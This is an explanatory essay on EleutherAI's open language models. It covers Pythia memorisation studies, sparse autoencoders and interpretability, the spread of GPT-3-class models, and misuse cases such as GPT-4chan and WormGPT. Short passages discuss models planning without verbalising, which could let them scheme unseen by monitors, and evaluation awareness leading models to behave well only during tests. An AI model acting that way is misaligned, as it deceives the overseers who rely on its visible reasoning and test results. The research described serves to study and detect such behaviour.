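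After about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on numbers that were more common in the training data. Smaller models mostly didn't show this pattern. Those with fewer than a billion parameters were bad at the tasks even late in training, so a number's frequency could make little difference to their accuracy. On multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most common and the rarest tenth of the numbers widened as training went on.

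This is good evidence for EleutherAI's case. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, so a researcher with nothing bigger would probably have missed the effect. But the model at the threshold is equivalent in size and design to GPT-Neo 2.7B, which EleutherAI had regarded as practice, so the result doesn't show that anyone needed 20 billion parameters.

Memorisation gave a more awkward result. Before paying to train a large model, a developer might want to know whether it will memorise a particular set of private records. The cheap approach is to train a small model on the same data and see what it memorises. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach by comparing the smaller Pythia models with the largest. It used the same kind of test as the earlier study of GPT-Neo and GPT-J, with a 32-token prompt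 and a 32-token continuation.

| Smaller model | Share of the 12B model's memorised passages that it also memorised | Share of its own memorised passages that the 12B model also memorised |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19.7% | 95.6% |
| 410M | 40.1% | 94.0% |
| 1.4B | 55.4% | 92.6% |
| 2.8B | 65.8% | 90.9% |
| 6.9B | 79.5% | 88.4% |

If the 12-billion-parameter model memorises 1,000 passages, the smallest model would flag about 206 passages, only nine of them wrongly, but would miss 803 of the 1,000. A developer worried about private records cares most about the misses. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which is more than half the size of the 12-billion-parameter one, would miss about 205.

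Partly trained copies of the large model were also poor substitutes for the finished one. The earliest copy the team tested, about 16% of the way through training, had memorised only half of the passages it had already seen that the finished model would memorise. The share passed 90% only when training was about 86% complete. An earlier draft of the paper gave much better figures because of an error in the analysis code, and the team changed its conclusions after correcting the figures.

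Biderman and colleagues used the term "emergent memorization" for cases where a large model memorises a passage and tests on smaller models gave no sign that it would. Earlier research had found that memorisation rises smoothly with model size on average, but this average is little help in predicting whether a model will memorise a particular passage. A researcher who wants to know what a large model has memorised therefore has to test that model or one close to it in size. In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues also found that memorised passages were spread evenly through training, although they had expected models to memorise later text more. A developer therefore could not protect a record by moving it to a different point in the training data.

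Researchers were still using the checkpoints to work on this problem almost four years after the release. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the memorisation in Pythia forms in the first 20,000 steps, and that the usual test, which requires all 32 tokens to match, detects it late. It also found that memorisation could be predicted much earlier in training than previous work had suggested. Partly trained copies therefore look more promising than they did in 2023, though using them still requires starting to train the large model.

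### How a sparse autoencoder works

Memorisation researchers study what a particular model has stored. Much of interpretability research is about inventing tools, and researchers have been able to start that work on very small models. Sparse autoencoders are the best example, because researchers went from applying them to Pythia's smallest model to applying them to a commercial product in less than a year.

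A single neuron (one unit in a network's MLP) often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Researchers call this superposition. Finding these combinations, called features, would give researchers a more readable account of what the model represents.

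Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, looked for features in two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. One of the lead authors, Hoagy Cunningham, was affiliated with EleutherAI. The method works in four steps:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the hidden state x at one layer for every token. In Pythia-70M, x is a list of 512 numbers.
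2. Train a small extra network, the autoencoder, to convert x into a longer list c, with one entry for each feature.
3. Have the autoencoder rebuild x from c alone, and penalise it both for errors and for using many features at once.
4. Read the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and work out what they have in common.

The mathematics for steps 2 and 3 is:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

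loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Each row of the matrix M holds the direction of one feature, and b is a list of learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature that doesn't match the hidden state is left out of the sum. The rebuilt state x̂ is the sum of the active features, each multiplied by its entry in c. The first part of the loss measures the error in rebuilding x. The second is the sum of the entries of c, weighted by the constant α.

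Suppose a hidden state is (1.2, 1.6), and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the state exactly with 1.2 of the first feature and 1.6 of the second, or with 2 of the third alone. If α is 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for the first solution and 0.20 for the second, so training pushes the autoencoder towards using one feature. If the third direction stands for something a person would recognise, such as legal language, the researcher has found a useful feature.

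Reading thousands of features by hand would take too long, so Cunningham and colleagues borrowed the method that OpenAI had used on GPT-2's neurons. GPT-4 described each feature, and a language model used the description to predict the feature's activations. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. On average, the features scored well above individual neurons and the directions that older statistical methods found, but the scores varied widely. A feature for the letter W scored 0.55, while one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so its description was useless for predicting activations. The features' advantage also shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last.

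Cunningham and colleagues also checked that the features affect what the model does. When they removed a feature that responds to apostrophes, the model became less likely to predict the "s" that often follows one. In another test, they gave the 410-million-parameter model a sentence about two people and tried to make it behave as though one of them had a different name. Editing features took fewer and smaller changes than editing directions from a standard statistical method.

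### From a one-layer model to Claude

Anthropic developed the same method in parallel. Bricken and colleagues could have started with Claude, their company's commercial model, but they built a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons because it was about the simplest model they did not understand. It was far simpler than anything in the Pythia suite. They trained it on EleutherAI's Pile, then trained autoencoders of several sizes on its activations and studied one with 4,096 features in detail.

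The early work on small models left open whether the method would work on a large commercial model. Anthropic answered that question eight months later in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The team, which included Cunningham, trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in commercial use. The smallest had about 1 million features and the largest about 34 million.

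Templeton and colleagues found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, neuroscience and insecure program code. Many responded to the same idea in several languages, and some responded to images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. Other features were connected with deception, flattery and the pursuit of power. They warned against reading too much into these, because a feature for lying may reflect only the model's knowledge of what lying is.

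The large autoencoders had obvious flaws. About 65% of the features in the biggest one never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use. Fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the hidden state. The variation they missed could include something important.

Experiments on Pythia or a one-layer model could not have shown that the method scales. An experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet could, but only Anthropic was able to run it. For reasons of safety and competition, Anthropic doesn't publish the model's weights or size, and the team left the units off some of its graphs. Outsiders who wanted to check the result had to try the method on other models.

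### Planning ahead

Small models may lack some abilities altogether. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested whether language models plan what they will write without putting the plan into words. A model that could do this might scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its written reasoning. The study used five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

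Their simplest test used a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so the model has to represent the noun before it chooses between "a" and "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters did somewhat better, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

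Hanna and Ameisen studied the models with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder learns to imitate one of the model's MLPs using features that are mostly inactive. In the largest model, a feature for "accountant" was active before the model wrote the article "an". When the researchers switched off such features, the model became less likely to write "an". The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters had some of these features too, and when the researchers made them five times as strong, the models got many more of the "an" sentences right. Researchers can therefore study the beginnings of a mechanism in models that are too weak to use it reliably, but they may need a stronger model to know what to look for.

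In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before it starts a line, then writes the line to lead up to that word. In a harder test, Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen models the first lines of 985 couplets. The larger models rhymed more than half the time, but they did not build the line around the rhyme as Claude had. So outsiders using the best-studied open models could not reproduce a safety-relevant behaviour that Anthropic had observed in its own model.

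Size may not be the reason. Anthropic hasn't published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the models also differ in their training. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to ability. The largest Qwen model in the internal analysis has fewer parameters than GPT-NeoX-20B but is much stronger, because Alibaba trained it years later on far more text. EleutherAI was right that some behaviour appears only in more capable models, though by 2026 a developer could make a model more capable without adding parameters.

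### Which models researchers study now

AI companies do most of the interpretability research on the strongest models, since outside evaluators rarely see the internals. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen's study, which they believe is the largest of its kind on open models, examined no model larger than 14 billion parameters. Anthropic also helped, since Ameisen works there and Hanna did the work on an Anthropic fellowship.

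Independent researchers tend to use models that already have good tools. Autoencoders for large models are expensive to train, so a company that publishes them makes its own models much easier to study. Google's Gemma Scope 2 offers autoencoders and transcoders for every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Llama Scope provides autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Even popular models lack some tools. In October 2025, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reported no known public transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B or Pythia-70M.

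*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) illustrates current practice. It used Gemma 3 27B and its public autoencoders because it aimed to check the tools that people in the field use. It repeated the main analysis on the 1 billion and 12 billion parameter versions and on Llama 3.1 8B. The general pattern held, so the smallest model would have given much the same answer to the paper's question as the largest.

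Researchers also still use older models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reran an earlier study on the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, the models the original used, before trying Llama 3.1 8B. The NDIF team similarly found in 2024 that most recent interpretability papers were about weak models. Cost is one reason, but habit and the supply of tools probably matter too, since a finding on GPT-2 is easier to compare with other findings on GPT-2.

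Gemma, Llama and Qwen are open-weight models, but their developers don't publish the full training data. Researchers can look for features in them, but can't trace a behaviour back to the text it came from. For that they need a fully open family such as Pythia or OLMo. The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo's data, code and checkpoints along with its weights, and its OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match a model's output word for word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that Biderman helped to supervise, has separate chapters on how models learn and on tracing behaviour back to training data. Research of this kind developed around models like Pythia, and the strongest open-weight models still can't replace them for this work.

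### Methods and behaviours

Small models have mostly been enough for inventing methods. Researchers first used the logit lens and causal tracing on GPT-2, and sparse autoencoders on even smaller models. Small models are cheap enough to run that researchers can repeat an experiment hundreds of times. EleutherAI's most useful contribution in this area was a set of models that differed only in size and came with their training data. Its 20-billion-parameter model added little.

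The case for strong models is better when researchers want to study a particular behaviour. A model can't deceive anyone in the sense that worries safety researchers unless it can work out what the other person believes. Similarly, researchers can't study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, in a model that can't tell a test from ordinary use. That ability could lead a model to behave well only during tests. Researchers can train a weak model to act out either behaviour and practise detecting it, but a detector that catches the trained behaviour may miss one that a stronger model developed by itself. Barez and colleagues warn that as models grow, the gap between what they can do and what researchers understand about them may widen, and that deception could go unnoticed as a result.

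EleutherAI now lists deception and evaluation awareness among its research subjects. To study these, independent researchers need models close in ability to the ones people use, whatever their parameter count. Since EleutherAI stopped trying to train ever larger models, these researchers have depended on companies such as Google, Meta and Alibaba to release such models.

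## Would GPT-3-class models have spread anyway?

In 2021 EleutherAI argued that GPT-3-class models would spread whatever it did, and that trying to keep them from bad actors was futile. The argument combines three predictions:

- Well-funded organisations would build models like GPT-3 for themselves.
- Almost anyone could build one.
- The weights of such models would become public even if EleutherAI published nothing.

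EleutherAI made the two predictions about building outright. It only implied that the weights would become public.

### Cottier's study

The best evidence on all three predictions comes from Ben Cottier's Rethink Priorities study of how GPT-3-class models spread, published as a series of posts around the end of 2022. Cottier examined nine models in detail, including GPT-NeoX-20B, and surveyed every similar model he could find up to September 2022. He used papers, public databases and conversations with people who had built the models. Sid Black and Stella Biderman, who contributed most to GPT-NeoX-20B, both answered his questions.

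Cottier first had to decide which models to count. By his definition, a GPT-3-like model is a dense model that predicts text one token at a time, and whose developer used at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it, on a suitable amount of text for its size. He treated the number of operations as a rough sign of ability, while admitting that a developer can waste any amount of computing. A common approximation for the number of operations is:

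C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For GPT-3 the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³, so Cottier's threshold is about a third of GPT-3's total. He found 13 models that met the definition. GPT-NeoX-20B did not, because he estimated that its training took 9.3 × 10²² operations, 7% below the threshold.

Many of his figures are best guesses, and he usually gave a range he was 90% confident contained the true number. Some of the comparisons between models rest on little evidence. He spent about half an hour looking for details of one Korean model and two hours on a Chinese one. Models trained in other languages also can't take quite the same tests as GPT-3. He could count only the models that developers had announced.

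### Well-funded organisations

The table lists the main models in Cottier's survey that roughly matched or beat GPT-3. The dates are his estimates of when training finished, and the months are counted from May 2020, when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper.

| Model | Developer | Training finished | Months | Compared with GPT-3 | Who could get the weights in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | 7 | Better | Developer only |
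| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | 12 | Possibly equal | Developer only |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | June 2021 | 13 | Similar | Developer only |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | July 2021 | 14 | Better | Developers only |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | July 2021 | 14 | Probably equal | Developer only |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | September 2021 | 16 | Probably equal | Developer only |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | 18 | Better | Developer only |
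| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | 20 | Similar | Researchers, on request |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 26 | Similar | Anyone |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | August 2022 | 27 | Probably better | Approved applicants |

EleutherAI was right that organisations with money would build models like GPT-3. Even AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up that had raised a reported $34.5 million, built one about a year after GPT-3 came out.

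Most of these rivals took longer to catch up than the six-month lead that EleutherAI attributed to OpenAI. DeepMind came close to six months, but Geoffrey Irving, a researcher there, told Cottier that the company had started scaling up its language models before the GPT-3 paper, though the paper "did add an organizational push". Most of the others took between 12 and 18 months. Meta, which set out to replicate GPT-3, took about 23 months to publish a model that matched it. OpenAI's actual lead was even longer, because it held the paper back for some months after training the model, as a senior member of the company told Toby Shevlane.

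Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that laboratories like Google had the resources to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but she wasn't sure they would have made it a priority. Cottier thought Google was slow because its researchers took little interest in simply making language models larger. He guessed that GPT-3 sped up both DeepMind and Google by about six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

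This partly supports EleutherAI's claim that OpenAI did nearly all the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper. The paper showed rivals that scaling up worked, but interest in GPT-3 surged later, when people began posting demonstrations they had made with OpenAI's API. OpenAI's decision to sell access therefore had some of the effect that EleutherAI blamed on the paper.

The technical details in the GPT-3 paper helped other developers less than EleutherAI implied. Developers choose many settings before they train a model, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step, and finding good ones takes expensive trial runs. Cottier estimated that OpenAI's published settings saved anyone copying GPT-3 about 8% of the total computing cost. EleutherAI based its own settings on GPT-3's, which he thought saved it about two weeks.

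What OpenAI withheld mattered more. Cottier estimated that EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B two months sooner if OpenAI had published its training code, and that the lack of a ready-made dataset delayed the group by another four weeks. Because OpenAI kept the weights private, the public waited about two years for a model that matched GPT-3.

### Small groups

The prediction that "just about anyone" could build such a model was largely wrong. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, working alone or with academics or a government. In the two years after GPT-3, no university, independent group or very small company built one on its own.

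Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 and OPT-175B show how much the cost fell, and how much remained:

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including trial runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

The sevenfold fall in cost is approximate, because the range for GPT-3's final run was $5 million to $33 million. Most of the fall came from better hardware. Meta trained OPT-175B on Nvidia's A100 chips, which could do up to six times as much work per rental dollar as the V100s OpenAI had used. Free software also helped. Meta, AI21 Labs, BigScience and EleutherAI all used Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which handles the difficult job of splitting one model across many chips.

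Money and skill could partly replace each other. Cottier estimated that an organisation with only $2 million for computing could have matched GPT-3 by May 2022 if it had the staff and hardware of a leading laboratory. With $10 million, four people with two years of combined full-time experience in training billion-parameter models could probably have done it. EleutherAI had the people but far less than $10 million.

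One of the Brown University students who rebuilt GPT-2 told Shevlane that, with Nvidia's code and enough money, a high school student could do the same. GPT-2 was much smaller than GPT-3, and he still listed money as a condition.

The prediction became more reasonable in March 2022, when DeepMind published new scaling laws showing that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Using these laws, Cottier calculated that a model with about 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3 if trained on about 1.17 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that takes 1.05 × 10²³ operations, a third of GPT-3's total. The final training run would cost about $290,000 on the developer's own hardware, or $960,000 on rented machines.

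Cottier guessed that about 100 organisations could afford to build a GPT-3-class model by August 2024, but that a shortage of skilled people would cut the number to about 20, which is far short of "just about anyone".

### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

Cottier counted GPT-NeoX as an unsuccessful attempt to replicate GPT-3. The only other project he found with the same explicit aim was Meta's OPT. EleutherAI's supporters could reply that the group was able to train a model with 175 billion parameters and that stopping short of that size was partly a choice. There is some evidence for this, since the group's code could handle a model of that size and it had a sponsor with suitable hardware.

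EleutherAI's hardware is evidence for the opposite view. VentureBeat reported that the free TPUs EleutherAI got from Google would have taken at least two years to train a GPT-3-like model. CoreWeave's GPUs were better, but the group had only 96 for the final run. Biderman told Cottier that the group was "quite compute-constrained" and did less testing than it should have. She thought they had probably been a bit lucky that the run worked.

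Training a GPT-3-sized model on the 96 GPUs used for GPT-NeoX-20B would have taken roughly 16 months instead of eleven weeks. Training time grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. GPT-3 had about 8.5 times as many parameters as GPT-NeoX-20B and trained on about 300 billion tokens rather than 400 billion, so it would have taken about 6.4 times as long. With Cottier's higher estimate of the computing behind GPT-NeoX-20B, the time falls to a little over eight months. Even then, a run that began in November 2021 would have ended in about July 2022, the month BigScience released BLOOM. CoreWeave could have lent more GPUs, but hardware had been scarce all year.

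The smaller model also turned out to be a more efficient use of computing power than EleutherAI knew. Because training included a second, partial pass through the Pile, the model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. EleutherAI later described it as the first language model with the ratio of tokens to parameters that DeepMind's new scaling laws recommended, "completely by happenstance".

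Cottier calculated that GPT-NeoX-20B had more than enough parameters to match GPT-3 but had trained on only about a third of the tokens it would have needed. The whole Pile was about 300 billion tokens, so EleutherAI would have had to collect almost three times that much additional text. Cottier thought this was a much easier problem than finding the computing power, and believed that by December 2022 a group like EleutherAI could probably match GPT-3.

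By then few people were left to try. EleutherAI's volunteers had been working alongside full-time jobs, which the group came to see as the biggest limit on what it could achieve. Leahy had found that he could not get unpaid people to do boring work, and Biderman had found that the group was training people for highly paid jobs and then asking them to work for free. Those who stayed also had less reason to train another large model once Meta and BigScience had published theirs.

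### Public weights

At first, every company that built a GPT-3-class model kept it private. Cottier knew of no GPT-3-like model whose weights outsiders could get before May 2022, when Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers who applied. He estimated that about 1,000 people might qualify (range 200 to 3,000). BLOOM, which BigScience released that July, just over two years after GPT-3, was the first model of about GPT-3's ability that anyone could download.

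The companies had commercial reasons to keep their weights private, but Turc told Cottier that ethical concerns were the most important reason at Google, where managers worried about generative models falling into the wrong hands. Other companies published what helped their business. Nvidia released its training code, which encouraged people to buy its chips, but kept the weights of the model it had trained with that code.

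Meta and BigScience published their models in response to this secrecy. Meta wrote that restricted access was hindering research on robustness, bias and toxicity. BigScience, which Hugging Face had started with French state agencies, brought together researchers from many institutions. It complained that universities, nonprofits and small companies could barely study large language models, let alone create them.

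Meta and BigScience each chose to release a model, and each release depended on someone paying for the computing. French research agencies gave BigScience about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. If Meta's managers or the French agencies had decided differently, the wait would have been longer. In 2021, EleutherAI could reasonably expect someone to publish such a model eventually, because many people wanted one, but it had no good way of knowing whether that would take one year or five.

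### What inevitability does to the argument

If GPT-3-class models were going to become public anyway, EleutherAI's releases only changed the date. Suppose a release brings public access forward by T months. Researchers gain T extra months with the model, and so do people who want to misuse it. The net effect is:

net benefit = T × (r × B − d × H)

B is the value of the safety research people could do with the model each month, and r is the share of that value that would be lost without the release. H is the harm people could do with the model each month, and d is the share of that harm that comes from people with no other way to get such a model.

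The harm and the research benefit of a release are both proportional to T, the time until the next public model. If that model arrives a week later, the release does almost no harm and almost no good. EleutherAI therefore can't dismiss the harm because the models would have spread anyway and still count the full benefit. A shorter T makes the release matter less, but it doesn't make a harmful release beneficial.

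The spread of GPT-3-class models can help EleutherAI's case only by making d, the share of the damage that depends on the release, smaller than r, the share of the research benefit that depends on it. This happens if dangerous people can train their own models and researchers can't. EleutherAI guesses that over 99% of the damage would come from actors who could get the technology anyway, which would make d less than 0.01.

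With made-up values of 10 for B, 20 for H and 0.9 for r, each month of earlier access brings a net benefit of 9 − 0.2 = 8.8 if d is 0.01. If half the harm comes from people who couldn't have got a model elsewhere, d is 0.5 and each month brings a net harm of 1. The release breaks even when d is 0.45. Halving T halves the gain or loss in each case.

Cottier's results make a very small d harder to defend. Only AI companies and their partners could build GPT-3-class models in those two years, so spammers, fraudsters and small extremist groups had to use an API or wait for someone to publish a model. Most researchers could use an API too, but its owner can ban spammers and would usually have no reason to ban researchers. Publishing weights therefore adds more access for spammers than for researchers, which weakens EleutherAI's case. The argument then depends on how much harm spammers and other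 malicious users do with published weights.

The formula leaves out factors that could favour either side. Research may be worth more if it comes early, because a method that exists before dangerous models arrive can help make them safe. Criminals may also take longer than researchers to find a use for a new model, in which case a short T mostly benefits research. But a release could encourage other developers to publish stronger models.

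### How many months EleutherAI gained

T can be estimated from the release dates of comparable models. GPT-J-6B came out in June 2021, and the next public English model of the same type and at least the same size came out that December, as part of Meta's FairSeq family. T was therefore about six months.

The gap was shorter for GPT-NeoX-20B, released in February 2022. In May, Meta let anyone download several of the smaller OPT models, including one with 30 billion parameters, which makes T about three months. Meta's licence did not allow commercial use, so companies building products had a stronger reason than researchers to keep using GPT-NeoX-20B until BLOOM came out in July, five months after GPT-NeoX-20B.

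EleutherAI's releases as a whole had a larger effect than these figures suggest. Without the group, the best freely available English model of this kind would probably have stayed close to GPT-2's size for another nine months, from March 2021, when GPT-Neo came out, until Meta released FairSeq in December.

EleutherAI never published a model that was GPT-3-like by Cottier's definition, so its own weights can't have brought forward the date when the public got a model equal to GPT-3. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B matter in these calculations only as weaker substitutes.

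All these estimates assume that Meta and BigScience would have released their models on the same dates without EleutherAI. T should be larger if EleutherAI's work helped them, and smaller if another group would have met the demand instead.

### EleutherAI's influence on later models

EleutherAI helped several of the projects that made large models public. Meta used part of the Pile to train OPT-175B. Cottier thought this might have saved Meta more than a week, but he was unsure because Meta also used other datasets and outside data can cause more trouble than it saves. He also estimated that access to OpenAI's code would have saved Meta only about two weeks, so a large company evidently benefited less from such help than volunteers did.

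EleutherAI's members also worked on BLOOM. EleutherAI says in its second retrospective that Biderman and one other member became heavily involved in BigScience in mid-2022, and the group now says its members "seeded or contributed to" BLOOM and other projects. Black told Cottier that Stas Bekman, of Hugging Face, probably drove BLOOM's development most. A few dozen people worked on the model's design and the French state paid for the computing, so BLOOM would very likely have existed without EleutherAI.

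The GPT-NeoX code had less influence on the largest models than its fame might suggest. EleutherAI built it on Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, and the teams behind OPT-175B and BLOOM also used Megatron-LM. EleutherAI's code mattered more to people with few resources. A developer in Japan, probably working alone, used the GPT-J training code to make a 6.8-billion-parameter Japanese model. Cottier expected the published code for GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT and BLOOM to help many academics and independent researchers in the same way.

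This evidence creates some tension in EleutherAI's account of itself. In 2021 it argued that the technology would spread regardless, but in its later retrospective it credited its own efforts with freeing it from having to train large models. Both can be true if wide access was coming anyway and EleutherAI sped it up somewhat. Cottier's findings suggest that its help probably saved Meta and BigScience weeks rather than years. EleutherAI may also have made publishing weights seem more normal, but nobody has measured that effect.

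### Effects on the leading developers

Black and colleagues worried most that their release would speed up the race to more capable AI. Cottier found little sign that open weights did this. The leading developers had trained stronger models before any GPT-3-like weights became public. They were short of computing power and engineers, which another group's weights could not supply. He was 90% confident that the published training code for GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM would speed up these developers' future releases by no more than a month.

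Cottier expected a slightly larger effect on how well people could use existing models. When many people can try out prompts and further training, they find ways to get better results on particular tasks. He guessed that OPT-175B and BLOOM together would bring this kind of progress forward by about half a month, with a range from zero to two months. He also expected them to at least double the amount of such research. He thought the weights would make a limited difference because many researchers could already study a model's behaviour through an API.

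These estimates are reassuring for EleutherAI, but they are one researcher's judgements rather than measurements. The half-month figure also concerns OPT-175B and BLOOM, which came out when OpenAI's API was already widely available, whereas GPT-J had fewer public rivals when it appeared. Researchers used GPT-J to develop a better way of training models to reason, which leading companies could copy, and Cottier's figures for weights and code don't capture the value of a new idea.

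### LLaMA and after

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Following DeepMind's lesson, it trained relatively small models on far more text than GPT-3 was trained on, including the Pile's collection of books. It reported that the 13-billion-parameter version did better than GPT-3 on most tests. That version was close to the size Cottier had calculated a few months earlier.

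Meta offered the weights of LLaMA only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted them on the message board 4chan. The leak is the best support for EleutherAI's view that restricting access to a model eventually fails. It is weaker evidence that API-only access would fail, because Meta had sent copies to many people and could not control what they did with them.

That July, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and let most companies use it commercially. Google, Alibaba and others have since published the weights of models much stronger than GPT-3, though the best private models are stronger still. The spread that EleutherAI predicted happened, but mainly because large companies published models that only they could afford to train.

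In 2022 Cottier expected this reaction against closed models to last at least five years. He thought it was more likely than not to weaken substantially after that, because the leading developers might get so far ahead that nobody willing to publish could match them, or because the companies that had been publishing their models might decide that publishing had become too dangerous.

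## What harm came from the public weights?

EleutherAI expected its models to do little harm compared with what governments and companies could do, and thought keeping the models private wouldn't protect public debate. A good test of the first claim is what spammers, fraudsters and small extremist groups did with the downloaded weights. The three best-known cases all started from GPT-J.

### Marginal risk

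Someone who uses GPT-J to write a fraudulent email might have written the same email with ChatGPT or copied one from the web. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that misuse counts against open weights only to the extent that it exceeds what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as search engines. They call this excess the marginal risk. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) had proposed the same test a few months earlier.

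*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps of the method:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate how large the risk is without open models.
3. Find out what defences already exist.
4. Give evidence of how much the published weights add to the risk.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

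Suppose fraudsters send 1,000 emails a day written with GPT-J, and would have sent 900 of them anyway using a closed chatbot or old templates. The release is responsible for the other 100. If spam filters stop nine in ten, ten of those 100 reach someone.

Real figures of this kind are scarce. Kapoor and colleagues found that research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, was too limited to show the size of the marginal risk. Two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported that most evaluations still didn't compare models systematically with such baselines. Some of the test's authors also have a stake in its results. Stella Biderman co-wrote the 2024 paper, and EleutherAI lists it among its publications. The idea is sound, but people can easily mistake a lack of evidence for marginal risk for evidence that there is none.

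The result also depends on the date. In June 2021, a spammer's alternatives to GPT-J were GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OpenAI's API, where the company could monitor and ban him. By the summer of 2023, they included ChatGPT, the leaked LLaMA weights and many other models.

### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber who covers AI research, announced that he had fine-tuned GPT-J on old posts from 4chan's politics board, where many users post racist and misogynist abuse. He used a public collection of about 3.3 million threads, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. He then let bots running the model post on the same board as if they were people. Andrey Kurenkov reported in The Gradient that the bots wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, about 15,000 of them within 24 hours.

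The figures come from Kilcher, who had good reason to promote the project, but other evidence supports the basic story. Users of the board noticed that something was posting everywhere. *Automated Trolling*, a case study, reports that they identified the bots after a few days, and that Kilcher adjusted the bots and sent them back.

Kilcher published the model on Hugging Face, along with code to run it but not the code for the bots. His documentation strongly advised against deploying it without strict limits. Hugging Face restricted access and then removed the model. By then, people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere.

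Fortune (2022) reported that Kilcher asked his critics for a concrete example of harm. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, replied that the bots had obviously fed the board's echo chamber and might have pushed somebody over the edge. Nobody identified such a person. After the dispute, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a safety researcher who led the criticism, received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. People sent those messages, so this harm came more from the affair than from the model.

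Kilcher also challenged critics to name a likely harm that someone couldn't do with GPT-2 or GPT-J. This was an argument from marginal risk, made two years before Kapoor and colleagues' paper. Kurenkov answered that the release saved would-be imitators several steps, since the model was already trained to produce abuse. Both points are reasonable, and the board was already so abusive that 30,000 more posts probably changed little. For judging the release of GPT-J itself, though, the baseline is GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-Neo models, which could also produce hateful text, but less fluently.

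The research value was slight too. Kilcher pointed out that GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Kurenkov noted that all of these models scored worse than random guessing, so a model could improve its score by forgetting things. He thought GPT-4chan might help people build hate speech detectors, but other teams had already trained similar generators for that purpose without publishing them.

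### WormGPT

From June 2023, a seller on Hack Forums, a site popular with criminals, offered a chatbot called WormGPT as a replacement for ChatGPT without the rules. SlashNext, an email security company, asked WormGPT to write an email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice. In a post that Security Boulevard republished as *WormGPT* (2023), SlashNext called the email "remarkably persuasive". The post described only that test and did not report any victims.

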